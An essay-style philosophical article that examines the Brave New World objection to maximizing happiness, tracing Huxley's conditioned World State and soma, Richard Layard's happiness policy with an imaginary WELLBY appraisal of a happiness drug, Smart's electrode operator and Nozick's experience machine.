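# Engineered contentment: the Brave New World objection to maximizing happiness

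## What does Huxley's happy state do, and what is the objection drawn from it?

The Brave New World objection is an argument against treating happiness as the one thing a government should maximize. If only happiness counts, the best policy might be to drug people into contentment, or to train them from infancy to like whatever life awaits them. Hardly anyone accepts that, so something besides happiness must count. The argument draws on *Brave New World*, a satire by the English novelist Aldous Huxley (1932) about a World State some six centuries ahead whose rulers have done away with war, poverty, family life and nearly all distress. Whether the objection works depends a good deal on the details of that state and of its rulers' defence of it, though critics of happiness as a political goal often cite the book by its title alone.

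### How the World State makes people content

The story opens in a London hatchery. Nobody in this society has parents. Technicians fertilize eggs in the laboratory, grow the embryos in bottles on a conveyor for 267 days, and sort them into five castes, from the Alphas who manage to the Epsilons who do menial work. Eggs for the three lower castes go through Bokanovsky's Process, which repeatedly checks an egg's growth so that it buds into as many as ninety-six identical embryos. The technicians fit each embryo to its job. They keep Epsilons short of oxygen, because Epsilon work needs no human intelligence. They pair coolness with hard X-rays for future miners and steelworkers, so that they will have a horror of cold and do well in the tropics. The hatchery's Director tells visiting students that the secret of happiness and virtue is "liking what you've got to do".

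Once babies leave the bottle, the state begins conditioning them. Conditioning means shaping what people want or enjoy by training, reward, punishment or repetition, without giving them reasons. Nurses put eight-month-old babies of the Delta caste in front of roses and picture books, wait until the babies are playing happily, then set off sirens and electrify the floor. The Director expects two hundred such lessons to make the babies hate books and flowers for life. The state keeps Deltas away from books because they might read something that undoes their training. It discourages a love of flowers for economic reasons. An earlier policy taught the lower castes to love the countryside so that they would pay for transport to it, and they did, but they bought nothing once they were there. The state now teaches them to hate nature and to love country sports that need elaborate equipment.

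Finer attitudes need words, so the state plays recorded lessons at night through loudspeakers under the children's pillows. Children of the Beta caste, second from the top, hear that Alphas work frightfully hard, that Gammas are stupid, and that they are awfully glad to be Betas. The lesson repeats 120 times a session, three sessions a week, for thirty months. Earlier researchers had tried to teach facts this way and failed. One boy could recite that the Nile is the longest river in Africa but could not say which river was the longest. This problem doesn't arise with moral attitudes, because the Director does not want the children to understand them and says that moral education should never be rational.

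The state rations out soma, a pleasure drug, to treat whatever unhappiness is left. Nicol (2007), in *Brave New World at 75*, quotes the novel's dosage: half a gramme for a half-holiday, a gramme for a weekend, three for "a dark eternity on the moon". Soma leaves no hangover, and its name has come to mean any imagined happiness drug without serious side effects. Most citizens take it gladly, but the state also gives it to people who haven't asked for it. John, an outsider known as the Savage, grew up on a reservation in New Mexico with a volume of Shakespeare. His mother came from London, and after she dies in a soma stupor in a hospital there, he throws the Delta workers' ration out of a window and tells them that he will make them free whether they like it or not. They riot, and the police spray soma vapour over the crowd until the fighting stops.

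### The Controller and the Savage

The police take John to Mustapha Mond, one of the ten World Controllers, and the two argue for two chapters. Mond is a former physicist who keeps a Bible and other forbidden books in a safe. He openly admits that *Othello* is better than the "feelies", films that the audience can feel as well as see, but says that society had to give up high art for stability. He explains that nobody can write tragedies without social instability, and that people who get what they want, and never want what they cannot get, would not understand one. Science has been reduced to a set of recipes that nobody may question, because any real discovery could upset that stability. Religion went because it consoled people for age and loss, and citizens now stay young and prosperous until they die.

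John asks why the Controllers do not make everybody an Alpha. Mond answers with the Cyprus experiment. The Controllers cleared the island and settled it with 22,000 Alphas, gave them all the farm and factory equipment, and left them to govern themselves. They neglected the land, factory workers went on strike, and everyone with a low-grade job schemed to get a better one. Within six years they were fighting a civil war, and when 19,000 had died, the survivors asked the Controllers to resume governing the island. Mond concludes that the best population is shaped like an iceberg, with eight-ninths below the waterline, and he adds that those below are happier than those above.

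This is weak evidence even inside the story. The Controllers had conditioned the colonists to dislike menial work before they arrived. Mond also says that the state refuses to use thousands of plans for labour-saving processes held by his Inventions Office, and that it could synthesize all its food. A colony with those machines would have had less drudgery to fight over, and Mond doesn't say whether the Alphas could have had them. His other experiment has a similar flaw. The state once put the whole of Ireland on a four-hour day. Unrest grew and people took more soma, and Mond infers that leisure would be cruel to labourers. But the state had bred and conditioned the Irish workers too, and he doesn't compare them with anyone else.

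John makes a better argument in the next chapter, using Edmund, the villain of *King Lear*, who dies of his wounds believing that the gods are just. Mond says that a modern Edmund would be sitting in an armchair with his arm round a girl, chewing sex-hormone gum. John asks whether that Edmund has not been punished just as heavily, since his pleasures have degraded him. Mond in effect asks what position he has been degraded from. As a happy, hard-working consumer the man is perfect, Mond says, and one has to stick to one set of postulates. John answers with a line from Shakespeare to the effect that a thing can be precious in itself and not only because someone prizes it. Their philosophical disagreement is over whether a life can go badly for a man who is entirely content with it. John holds that it can, and Mond does not refute him but refuses to judge lives by that standard.

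The exchange then turns to danger and effort. Mond agrees that people need some excitement, so a compulsory monthly treatment floods their bodies with adrenalin and gives them the physical equivalent of fear and rage. John says he likes the inconveniences and wants God, poetry, real danger, freedom, goodness and sin. Mond tells him he is claiming the right to be unhappy, and John claims it along with everything Mond says comes with it, including old age, syphilis, cancer, hunger, lice, typhoid, constant fear of tomorrow and agonizing pain.

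John concedes too much in this scene, because a state can cure typhoid without banning *Othello*. Huxley later agreed. In a 1946 foreword, he wrote that the story's most serious defect was giving John only two alternatives, an insane life in utopia and a primitive one in an Indian village. If he rewrote the book, he said, he would add a community of exiles living sanely between the two. He tried to portray such a society in his last novel, *Island*. Later readers have also found Mond hard to dismiss. Franck (2013), in *Brave New World, Plato's Republic, and Our Scientific Regime*, shares John's repugnance at the World State but is surprised by how good Mond's arguments are.

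### Is happiness the aim?

Mond and John use "happiness" loosely, and the objection changes depending on what the word means. Felt happiness is how good or bad a person's experience is from moment to moment. A commuter has little of it in a traffic jam and more when the road clears. Life satisfaction is a person's own judgement of how their life is going, usually given on a scale from 0 to 10. The mother of a newborn may cry from tiredness most nights and still rate her life a nine.

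Well-being is what makes a life go well for the person who lives it, which may or may not be the same as happiness. Suppose a man is cheerful all year because he doesn't know that his business partner is emptying the firm's account. People who agree on how he felt can still disagree on whether the year went well for him. Hedonism is the theory that well-being consists only of pleasure and the absence of pain. On that theory, an hour in the dentist's chair benefits a patient only by preventing toothache and making later pleasures possible. The greatest-happiness principle is the rule that the right act or policy is the one that produces the most happiness, counting everyone's happiness equally. A town council with money for either a night bus or a fountain would, on this rule, pick whichever added more to the residents' happiness.

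The World State raises felt happiness with soma and life satisfaction with messages played to children over loudspeakers. A woman who heard for thirty months of her childhood that she was glad to be a Beta would presumably report high satisfaction in a survey, but we would learn little about her life from her score.

The state may not be trying to maximize either of these, although Mond talks as if it is. He says he gave up science to serve other people's happiness, not his own. Franck quotes an earlier scene in which Mond forbids the publication of a brilliant biology paper because it might make the higher castes lose their faith in happiness "as the Sovereign Good". Mond suspects they would be right to lose it, but he signs the ban anyway and thinks how much fun it would be not to have to bother about happiness.

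But when Mond explains the system to students, the word he repeats is stability, "the primal and the ultimate need". He argues that industry has allowed the world's population to double and that half would starve if the machines stopped, so the machines need tending by men who are "stable in contentment". The state therefore wants people to be happy so that they keep the machines running. Their contentment is also rather flat. Mond holds that strong feeling builds up between a desire and its satisfaction, so the state shortens the interval. He tells the students that it has taken pains to keep them, as far as possible, from having emotions at all. Someone who wanted as much felt happiness as possible would hardly begin by removing the most intense feelings. When Mond is asked why he does not make everybody an Alpha, he first answers that the Controllers have no wish to have their throats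 cut.

The roses are the best test of whether the state aims at happiness or stability, because there the two aims conflict. The Deltas had a free and harmless pleasure, and the state abolished it because, in the Director's words, "a love of nature keeps no factories busy". He doesn't argue that country sports make up for the loss, and nobody in the scene asks whether they do. On this evidence, the World State aims at stability and keeps people content because that is the easiest way to achieve it.

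Huxley says nearly as much in the 1946 foreword, where he writes that the rulers are not madmen and that their aim is social stability. He argues that clubs and firing squads are inefficient, and that an efficient totalitarian state would rule people who need no coercion because they love their servitude. He therefore predicts that the great government research projects of the future, on the scale of the one that built the atomic bomb, will study what politicians and scientists will call "the problem of happiness". He assumes economic security as a precondition and names four inventions the rulers would also need: better techniques of suggestion, a science of human differences for assigning people to jobs, a less harmful and more pleasurable substitute for alcohol, and a foolproof system of eugenics. In 1931 he had set the story six hundred years in the future, but by 1946 he thought the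 horror might arrive within a century.

Huxley's own position had been less settled than the foreword suggests. David Bradshaw's introduction (1994) to the novel records that in 1931, while writing the book during the slump, Huxley called stability the primal and ultimate need, and that he wanted national planning on something like the Soviet model. When a journalist asked him in 1935 whether he sided with the Savage or with conditioned stability, he reportedly said that he sided with neither and that there was a mean between the two.

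All this makes the novel weaker evidence against maximizing happiness, since a reader who recoils from the World State is recoiling from a regime with a different goal. But it does not answer the objection. We can imagine a similar state that lets the Deltas enjoy roses and whose rulers care only about how people feel. We can then ask whether those rulers should hand out soma.

### The objection in numbered form

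Set out in steps, the objection looks like this:

1. Only happiness matters in itself.
2. A government should therefore produce as much happiness as it can.
3. Engineered contentment, whether by drug or by conditioning, would produce more happiness than any other policy.
4. So a government should supply engineered contentment.
5. Yet a government should not supply it.

Step 4 follows from 2 and 3, and it contradicts 5. Anyone who accepts 5 therefore has to reject either 2 or 3. Most people who use the objection reject 2, because they think the objection shows 1 to be false, and 2 depends on 1.

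John rejects the claim that only happiness matters. Huxley rejected it too in 1946, when he described a sane community that would follow a "Higher Utilitarianism" and put the greatest-happiness principle second to the pursuit of mystical knowledge. The best-known philosophical argument against the claim is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that gives people any experiences they like while their bodies float in a tank.

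Someone can also think that happiness is all that matters and still not want the state to maximize it, because step 2 follows from step 1 only if governments can be trusted with the job. *Solving Happiness*, an essay that opens with Huxley's line about government inquiries and applies it to present-day happiness policy, draws on the political philosopher Isaiah Berlin. It argues that reasonable people disagree about what a good life is, so a government that tries to settle the matter for everyone will probably end up coercing people, and it should limit itself to protecting them from interference. This argument does not dispute hedonism as a theory of what is good for a person.

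A defender of happiness policy, such as the economist Richard Layard, would do best to dispute step 3. They could argue that no drug can deliver lasting contentment, or that decent work, friends and medical care deliver more. Because the novel is fiction, it cannot settle this question of fact, but it does contain a hint. Franck points out that the breeding and conditioning leave an undercurrent of discontent, so the citizens also need soma, the monthly dose of artificial passion and regular communal orgies.

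The remaining option is to deny step 5 and accept the drug. Bertrand Russell tried to do so. In a review that Nicol quotes at length, he wrote that at moments he could make himself think the novel's well-ordered world was an improvement on ours, but he could never make himself feel it. He suggested that one source of this revulsion is that we value happiness less than we sometimes think. He may well be right about people's attitudes, but a convinced hedonist can reply that people are often wrong about what is good for them, and that revulsion is not an argument. The strength of step 5 depends on what exactly people find revolting.

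### Four complaints in one picture

The World State is objectionable in at least four ways, which the novel never separates. One is that the satisfaction is unreal. John's mother dies believing she is on holiday while her son sits beside her bed, and Mond calls soma a holiday from the facts. This objection applies well to the drug but poorly to the conditioning, because a Delta who likes his shift, and the games and the girl after it, likes real things and has no illusions about them.

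The problem with his life seems to be more that it is shallow. He has the feelies and Obstacle Golf and will never have *Othello*. His life would be just as shallow if he had chosen the feelies without being conditioned, and Nicol argues that much of what the novel describes, from consumer culture to chemical treatment of troubled minds, has reached real societies through people's own choices. Shallowness is an objection to hedonism only if pleasures can be ranked by something other than how pleasant they are. Mond accepts such a ranking for art but denies that it has anything to do with happiness, which in his view "is never grand".

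Loss of freedom is a separate objection. If a hatchery used its sirens and electric floor to make every infant grow up devoted to Shakespeare and botany, the resulting pleasures would be deep and their objects real, but many people would still object to the method. Russell doubted that they had good grounds. He argued that ordinary children also get their tastes from pleasures and pains they did not choose, and also hear moral propaganda, though it is less competent. It seems, he wrote, that we object to moulding people only when someone does it well. The remark is unfair to parents who, unlike the loudspeakers, give reasons and tolerate being contradicted, but it shows that anyone who makes this objection has to explain which influences take freedom away.

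Another complaint is about the Controllers' power. Ten people decide what two thousand million may read, want and know, and Mond remarks that since he makes the laws, he can also break them. This complaint dominates the 1946 foreword, and a hedonist can fully share it, because the Controllers are free to sacrifice their subjects' happiness whenever stability or the factories require it. It counts against step 2, which gives a government the job of making people happy, but it has no bearing on whether only happiness matters. A better test of that claim is an adult in a democracy who buys a safe mood pill at the pharmacy, knows what it does, and still works, sees her friends and reads Shakespeare. Readers who don't object to her choice were probably objecting to something in the World State other than its aim of happiness.

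## Does the greatest-happiness principle require a government to hand out a happiness drug?

Richard Layard, a labour economist and member of the House of Lords, is probably the best-known recent defender of the greatest-happiness principle in politics. Critics soon raised *Brave New World* against his 2005 book, *Happiness: Lessons from a New Science*. Layard accepts the first two steps of the objection almost unchanged, so if those steps require soma, he is committed to it. He holds that happiness is the only thing good in itself and that the right policy is the one that produces the most of it, with some extra weight for the miserable.

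### Layard's case for happiness alone

Layard makes his main argument in *Happiness is back*, a 2005 essay for Prospect magazine. He argues that people can explain why health is good, for example because nobody should be in pain, and why autonomy is good, because people feel better when they control their lives. But when asked why happiness is good, they can only answer that it is self-evident. He traces this to biology, since evolution has programmed us to enjoy what helps us survive. He then adds a sense of fairness, which he thinks is also partly inborn. When people have to divide a meal, most accept equal shares, because others count as much as they do. He concludes that someone who wants to be happy and grants that others count equally has arrived at the principle of the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham.

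*Richard Layard's blue pill utopia* (Arthur, 2007) quotes a blunt reply from Will Wilkinson, then at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Wilkinson says that he would give up some happiness to keep his autonomy, and would face suffering and death to stay free. He also argues that if having a further use stopped a thing from being good in itself, happiness would not be good in itself either, since happy people live longer and are kinder to others.

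Wilkinson has the stronger argument. Layard's test shows at most that happiness is one thing worth having for its own sake. The biology explains why people want to be happy, but it gives no reason to think that nothing else is worth wanting. The biology also fits badly with soma, because on Layard's account pleasure evolved because it drew our ancestors towards things that kept them alive, and a drug supplies the pleasure without those things.

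Layard's treatment of freedom is even more vulnerable. At a Brookings Institution briefing, *Happiness* (2005), he said that freedom matters because people feel miserable without it, and he cited the unhappiness of communist countries. Huxley's citizens are unfree but feel fine, so by this reasoning nothing is wrong with their lack of freedom.

Layard has held to this position since. Layard and De Neve (2023), in *Wellbeing*, present subjective wellbeing as "the overarching good" and challenge readers who accept the standard criticisms to propose an "operational" alternative philosophy. Layard had put the challenge more simply in a second Prospect essay, *Against unhappiness* (2007), asking what a government should promote if not happiness, and how else it should decide when liberty, equality and prosperity conflict. Johns and Ormerod (2007), in *Happiness, Economics and Public Policy*, answer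 that the alternative is democracy. They think there is no correct formula for such conflicts and that voters have to keep renegotiating them. That answer does not help an official who has to divide a budget soon, but the official's need for a measure does not show that the measure captures everything that matters.

### Allowing the drug and requiring it

*Just don't call it paternalism* (2005), Prospect's review of Layard's book, quotes his prediction that if anybody invents a happiness pill without side effects, "most of us will sometimes use it". The reviewer complains that Layard equivocates. If all we want is to maximize happiness, we should have no difficulty with distributing a drug that makes everyone perfectly happy. Yet the idea makes people uneasy, and the reviewer thinks this is because they care about authenticity, which Layard's theory leaves out. To be persuasive, a utilitarian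 would have to show either that the unease is a mistake or that respecting it makes people happier.

The complaint is fair, because in that sentence Layard predicts what people would do with the drug but doesn't say what a government should do with it. He went a little further at Brookings, where the economist Stanley Fischer asked what he thought of drugs and alcohol as ways of getting happy. Layard replied that he was no puritan and was "not against" substances that would make people happier "in a sustained way", but he did not favour any that produced hangovers.

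Even this is weaker than the greatest-happiness principle, under which the right policy is the one that produces the most happiness. If that policy is handing out the drug, a government acts wrongly if it merely allows pharmacies to sell it, or if it spends the money on parks instead. Readers of Arthur's post argued over the same distinction. Jason Soon thought the state should leave alone a single man who wants to spend his life on drugs, can pay for them and harms nobody. Another reader replied that tolerating a voluntary pill is very different from believing everyone should take it. Plenty of people with no interest in utilitarianism would agree with Soon, but Layard never quite says whether he would follow his principle further than that.

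Prospect's reviewer noticed the same hesitation elsewhere in the book. Layard wants to ban advertising to children under twelve, but if advertising makes people unhappy by making them want more, it is unclear why the ban should stop at that age. He believes stable families matter enormously to happiness, but accepts that the state should mostly stay out of adult relationships. The reviewer thinks Layard backs away whenever his argument leads towards illiberal policies.

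Arthur uses *The Matrix* to take Layard's position to its extreme. In the film, machines have defeated humanity and use people as batteries. They keep the bodies in pods and feed the brains a simulation of human civilization at its peak, while the real earth is dark and barren. Arthur argues that Layard would have to side with the machines against the human rebels, because the people in the pods feel better than they would outside. If only feelings count, it does not matter that the machines deceive and exploit people without their consent. Layard would also have to approve of Cypher, a rebel who bargains to return to the simulation as someone rich and important, with no memory of having left.

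Arthur overstates this slightly. A follower of Bentham compares the available options, and would desert the machines as soon as the rebels had a workable plan for making people happier in daylight. Arthur also treats Cypher's wish to forget as a sign that pleasure is not an end in itself, when Cypher may simply expect that knowing his steak is an illusion would spoil the meal. But his central point survives. Layard cannot count the deception itself against the machines. He can count only its effects on how people feel, and in the film most of the prisoners never find out. (His answer to Nozick's similar machine is mainly that nobody would believe it could work.)

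Samuel Brittan, a *Financial Times* columnist who opposed happiness policy, valued personal freedom and choice above any reading on a happiness meter. In a postscript to his commentary on Johns and Ormerod, he asks what is wrong with the World State and finds that he cannot use his own argument from freedom, because the state has conditioned its citizens not to yearn for something they have never known. He sets aside the electric shocks as a product of how Huxley constructed the story. He thinks the weak spot is soma, because he knows of no happiness drug that has no bad side effects or after-effects and would let the world's work continue if everyone took it, and he doubts that there will be one. "If there were a genuine soma I would have to rethink my attitudes," he writes, and he expects that most other people would too.

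Brittan does not say what he would think afterwards, but he has made his opposition to soma depend on pharmacology. That is a large concession from someone who began by arguing from freedom. He probably gave up that argument too early. He could have objected to the conditioning itself, since it removed people's ability to choose otherwise before they were old enough to use it.

### An illustrative appraisal

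British officials could use an existing unit, the WELLBY, to make the case for such a drug. One WELLBY is one point of life satisfaction on a 0 to 10 scale, for one person for one year. The UK Treasury's 2021 guidance valued it at £13,000 in 2019 prices. The following illustration uses that value, but the drug, its effect and its cost are imaginary.

Suppose the drug raises the life satisfaction of 1 million people by 0.5 points each for a year, and costs £500 per person to buy and dispense.

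- Gain: 1,000,000 × 0.5 × 1 year = 500,000 WELLBYs
- Value of the gain: 500,000 × £13,000 = £6.5 billion
- Cost: 1,000,000 × £500 = £500 million
- Net benefit: £6 billion

Each pound spent buys £13 worth of satisfaction, and the scheme would break even at a cost of £6,500 a person. Few public programmes could match that return. Using today's prices would raise both the value and the cost, so the ratio would not change much.

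The calculation does not depend on why people are more satisfied. If a million people each gained half a point by making friends or finding better work, that would also be worth £6.5 billion. A rise from 2 to 2.5 also counts the same as a rise from 8 to 8.5. The scale measures how people judge their lives, whereas Layard's principle concerns how they feel, and a drug might lead people to rate their lives more highly without making their days any more pleasant.

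Effects on other people could reverse the result. Suppose each taker has ten relatives, friends and colleagues who do not take the drug, and the taker's detachment lowers each one's life satisfaction by 0.05 points. A survey could easily miss a change that small, but over 10 million people it comes to 500,000 WELLBYs and wipes out the gain.

A proper appraisal would look for such effects. The Green Book, the Treasury's manual for judging spending proposals, asks officials to count costs and benefits to society as a whole, consider which groups gain and lose, test their assumptions, and describe important effects that they cannot price. Lost output, neglected children, dependence on the drug and the risk that it stops working would therefore all count. Layard could welcome the inclusion of each, because they all affect happiness sooner or later. But since the appraisal also covers unpriced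 effects, a minister could reject the scheme because it is degrading or takes away people's independence, even if nobody feels any worse for it, which a strict follower of the greatest-happiness principle could not do.

### Replies that depend on the facts

A utilitarian can oppose the drug without giving up the principle by arguing that handing it out would not produce the most happiness. This argument may well succeed in practice, but to succeed in principle it would also have to hold in an imagined case where the facts it relies on were different.

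That obviously defeats Brittan's reply that no such drug exists. The reply also has the awkward consequence that, if the only thing wrong with soma is that nobody has invented it, the principle gives governments a reason to try to invent it. On the figures above, a one-in-a-hundred chance of finding the drug would be worth £60 million for every million people who would take it for a year. A consistent follower of Bentham would have to consider funding the government research into "the problem of happiness" that Huxley predicted as part of a nightmare.

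Another reply is that contented people may stop working, caring for one another and inventing things. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), J. J. C. Smart, who defends utilitarianism, imagines two brothers. One is docile and unambitious and enjoys himself hugely. The other is restless, strives for scientific success, and perhaps discovers a remedy for a disease that would have ruined many easy-going lives. Smart uses them to show why even a pure hedonist might prefer a discontented philosopher to a contented fool, since the philosopher may have less pleasure himself but bring more to others. *The Happy State*, an article in Philosophy Now, argues similarly that if reason only serves our passions, as David Hume held, people kept permanently warm and contented by a happy pill would have no reason to better themselves.

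The worry about work is serious in practice, but a government could meet it by limiting the dose, as the World State does when it allots half a gramme for a half-holiday. It could also give the drug to most people and withhold it from those whose restlessness is useful. The principle would then require scientists and doctors to stay unhappy for everyone else's benefit, much as Mustapha Mond says he gave up his own happiness to serve other people's. So the worry is at least as good a reason to ration the drug carefully as to have no drug at all.

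The same thing happens when utilitarians point to future people. If everyone counts, our descendants count too, and a generation that took soma and lost interest in science or having children would do them great harm. The size of the harm depends on whether a utilitarian wants to maximize total or average happiness. Smart prefers a universe of two million happy beings to one of a million equally happy beings, so for him an early end to the human race would be an enormous loss. On the average view the loss is less clear, because a short history of blissful people can have a higher average than a long history of moderately happy ones.

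Concern for future people is also a reason to wait. Citizens content with a mediocre drug may never look for anything better, and they might not want to undo the decision. But if the drug leaves science and family life intact, later generations can take it too, and counting them strengthens the case for it.

### Rules, rights and the danger of power

Layard defends the greatest-happiness principle against alarming conclusions by appealing to rules. In his 2010 article *The Greatest Happiness Principle*, he grants that nobody can evaluate every action against the principle moment by moment. He says people therefore need sub-rules such as honesty and kindness, which they follow as a matter of course and feel bad about breaking, and clearly defined rights embedded in a constitution. A right not to have the state tamper with your mood would fit easily among these. Officials make mistakes and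 drug companies lobby, so a firm ban on such tampering might well produce more happiness over a century than a series of clever exceptions.

But Layard adds that the greatest-happiness principle should settle conflicts between rules or rights. Soma would create such a conflict between the rule against tampering with people and the rule that governments should relieve misery. The principle would then apply, and by hypothesis it favours the drug.

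Smart had raised this problem for rule-utilitarianism, the view that we should judge an action by the consequences of everyone following a rule. He asks why someone who cares about human happiness would keep a rule when breaking it would do more good, and he calls doing so rule worship. He also cites David Lyons's argument that the view ends up equivalent to judging each action by its own consequences. If breaking a rule in some circumstances produces the best results, the best rule must include an exception for those circumstances. For example, "never drug citizens into contentment" would become "never drug them unless the drug is safe and everyone will be happier".

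A defender of the ban can answer that no real government could be trusted to tell when the exception applied. That is a good reason to leave the exception out of a constitution, and it makes the rule-based reply about as strong as a practical reply can be. But the reply still depends on governments making mistakes, so the rule would serve no purpose if the government were infallible and the drug were perfect.

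The danger of abuse deserves more attention than utilitarians usually give it. Layard reassures critics of the nanny state by pointing out that regulation makes people miserable, so a government following the greatest-happiness principle has reason to hold back. This safeguard is sensible in an ordinary country, but it fails under soma because drugged citizens would not be miserable about anything the government did. Rulers can normally learn from people's unhappiness that a policy is hurting them, and unhappy people have a motive to vote the rulers out. Handing out contentment would remove both the information and the motive. *The Happy State* similarly warns that total happiness would allow total control.

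Brittan's commentary on Johns and Ormerod gives a milder, real example. Bhutan makes gross national happiness the official basis of policy, and Brittan says this has led to compulsory national dress and the oppression of the ethnic Nepalese minority. He was a critic of happiness policy, and he does not show that the happiness target caused either. But a government can evidently make happiness its stated goal and still treat a minority badly.

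This is a strong argument against letting a government control the drug. But like the complaint about the Controllers' power, it would no longer apply if independent pharmacists could supply soma without risking anyone's liberty.

### Giving misery more weight

Layard disagrees with Bentham on one point. He thinks making a miserable person happier matters more than making a happy person happier by the same amount. At Brookings he explained why with the example of a policy that makes 95 people happier by one unit each and five others less happy by ten units each. Bentham would add these up to a gain of 45 units. Judging policies this way would allow a large majority to oppress a small minority, which Layard wants to rule out.

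In a footnote to the 2010 article, Layard turns this into a formula. If hᵢ is the happiness of person i, social welfare is

W = Σ hᵢ^α / α, where α is no greater than 1.

The number α sets how much extra weight the unhappy receive. When α is 1, the formula is Bentham's plain sum. As α falls towards minus infinity, only the worst-off person counts, a position Layard associates with the philosopher John Rawls. Layard thinks the main debate in ethics should now be about the value of α.

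When α is 1, raising one person's happiness from 2 to 3 is worth the same as raising another's from 8 to 9. When α is 0.5, helping the unhappier person is worth nearly twice as much, and when α is −1, it is worth twelve times as much. But the formula does not strictly rule out oppression. At any fixed α, small gains to enough people can outweigh a minority's loss, provided the minority's happiness stays above zero.

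The weighting matters a lot for real budgets. The imaginary drug produced 500,000 WELLBYs by adding half a point to a million lives. Therapy that raised 250,000 severely depressed people by two points each for a year would produce the same total, but Layard's formula would usually value it much more highly. His actual proposals follow that pattern and look very different from Mond's programme. In *Happiness is back* he reports that 40 per cent of the unhappiest twentieth of the British population are mentally ill, while only 20 per cent are poor. He complains that most people with clinical depression get ten minutes with a family doctor and some pills, when they would prefer psychotherapy.

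But giving extra weight to misery does not rule out soma. For every permitted value of α, W rises whenever one person becomes happier and nobody becomes less happy. Giving everyone a harmless happiness drug therefore always counts as an improvement, and the weighting only changes who should receive it first. The weighting even makes providing the drug more urgent, because a drug that lifted people out of despair would raise W more than one that cheered up the comfortable.

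Caring only about suffering would not help either. Smart discusses Karl Popper's suggestion that we should focus more on minimizing suffering than on maximizing happiness. He thinks this is a good rule of thumb, since people agree more readily about miseries than about goods. But as an ultimate principle, minimizing suffering has absurd results. Smart credits his brother, R. N. Smart, with pointing out that it would favour a benevolent tyrant who blew up the world and so prevented all future misery. Someone who held that principle would have little reason to object to soma.

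### Smart's electrode operator

Smart saw earlier than most that the practical replies would eventually stop working. His contribution to the 1973 book slightly revises an outline of utilitarian ethics he published in 1961. He begins with an experiment in which the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into the brains of rats. With the electrode in certain regions, a rat would learn to press a lever that switched on the current, neglect its food, and in some cases keep pressing every few seconds for hours. Smart imagines the pleasure-seeker of the future as a bald man with several electrodes in his skull, one for the pleasure of sex, one for eating, and one for drinking. He asks whether all our ethical planning should end in a few hours' work a week and long sessions at a switch. "Surely not," he answers. He adds that one wants to say men were made for higher things, even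 though one knows that evolution did not make them for anything.

Smart then removes the practical objections. Ordinary sensual pleasures often spoil later ones, but the electrode might not. People might also become so absorbed that they neglected everything else and the human race died out, so Smart supposes that the operator does his full share of work in the office or factory, then comes home to a few contented hours at the switch, with no ill effects. He also imagines that medicine, farming and engineering might advance so far that most people could spend most of their time this way without hunger or disease. Smart asks whether this would be the golden age we have been striving towards, and answers that the pure hedonist would surely have to say yes.

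He does not insist that everyone must agree, because utilitarians disagree about what makes an experience good. In his rough algebraic analogy, x is how pleasant an experience is, and y and z are other qualities, such as how complex or intellectual it is. Bentham counts only x. John Stuart Mill, who held that some pleasures are higher than others, multiplies x by y and z, so an experience without pleasure is worth nothing, but an intensely pleasant one may still be worth little. For G. E. Moore, the value is more like (x + 1) × y × z, so an experience such as acquiring knowledge can be valuable without any pleasure. At the switch, x is enormous while y and z are close to nothing, so Bentham must approve, but Mill and Moore need not.

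Mill's formula is the first reply that holds in principle, because Mill can still use it to condemn the operator's life after Smart has removed every side effect. But it requires Mill to give up the claim that only the amount of happiness matters. Layard would have to give up the same claim to adopt the formula, since he told his Brookings audience that happiness runs along a single dimension from misery to bliss.

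Smart also suspects that the word "happy" causes some of the trouble. The operator is certainly contented and enjoys himself, but calling someone happy also expresses approval of his state, including some willingness to be in it oneself. Most of us do not now want to become electrode operators, and we might dread the prospect even if we would be perfectly satisfied once we started. Smart compares this with a cable car he once rode up a steep mountain. He knew when he bought the ticket that he would soon regret it, yet he would have been annoyed if anyone had refused to sell it to him.

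This explains the hesitation well, but it gives a government little help. If happiness includes our approval, then soma fails to maximize happiness simply because we disapprove of it. Brittan objects to a similar move by followers of Aristotle, who count people as truly happy only if their contentment comes from high-minded activities. He says this builds in an ideal that its supporters should argue for openly. Our approval could also change. If everybody became an operator, everybody might approve of the life, and it would then count as happy.

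A pure hedonist may prefer to explain the disapproval away, using an argument Smart makes about a different example. He imagines a universe whose only inhabitant is a deluded sadist who enjoys the torments of people who do not exist. Smart thinks this universe is better than one whose only inhabitant grieves over the same imaginary torments. If we find that repugnant, he says, it is because sadists in our world always do harm, just as people who got an electric shock whenever they tasted cheese would come to dislike cheese. Smart does not apply this argument to the operator, but a hedonist easily could. Everyone has seen or heard of drugs ruining people's health and families, so we might recoil from a harmless one out of habit.

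That may explain part of the revulsion. It cannot easily explain why someone who understands that the operator works hard and stays healthy would still think the operator is missing something. Smart treats this disagreement as an ultimate difference in attitude. He thinks it matters little in practice for present decisions, because poetry and mathematics lead to so much further happiness that a hedonist already has good reasons to encourage them. He admits that this defence of the higher pleasures might not work "in a world made safe for electrode operators".

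## Does the experience machine show that feeling happy is not enough?

John Stuart Mill could condemn Smart's electrode operator because the operator's pleasures are simple. He would have more trouble with a machine that gave people the pleasures of writing poetry or doing philosophy. The philosopher Robert Nozick described such a machine in 1974. For decades, most philosophers thought his thought experiment refuted hedonism.

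### The machine and its successors

In *The Experience Machine*, a passage from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) supposes that neuropsychologists can stimulate the brain to produce any experience a person wants. The customer floats in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain, unaware that she is there, and believes that she is writing a great novel or making a friend. If she doesn't know what to ask for, she can choose from a library that companies have compiled by studying other people's lives. Every two years she comes out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose her experiences for the next two years.

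Nozick asks whether you would plug in, and he rules out some easy reasons for refusing. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay outside and look after them, and he tells readers to ignore who would service the machines. Any distress you might feel just before plugging in is trivial next to a lifetime of bliss.

Nozick expects people to refuse to plug into the experience machine, and he gives three reasons. The first is that we want to do certain things, and often want the experience of doing them only because we want to do them. The second is that we want to be a certain sort of person, and he thinks someone who has spent years plugged in is "an indeterminate blob". He says there is no answer to whether she is brave or kind, so plugging in is a kind of suicide. The third is that the machine confines people to a world no deeper than human beings can construct, and many want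 to stay open to contact with something deeper.

The second reason is the weakest, because it assumes that the machine makes the customer's decisions for her. In *The Experience Machine*, a survey of the debate, Bramble (2016) points out that a machine could improve the options a person seems to have and still let her choose among them. If she then dives into an imaginary river to save an imaginary child, believing the risk to be great, it is hard to see why that isn't courage.

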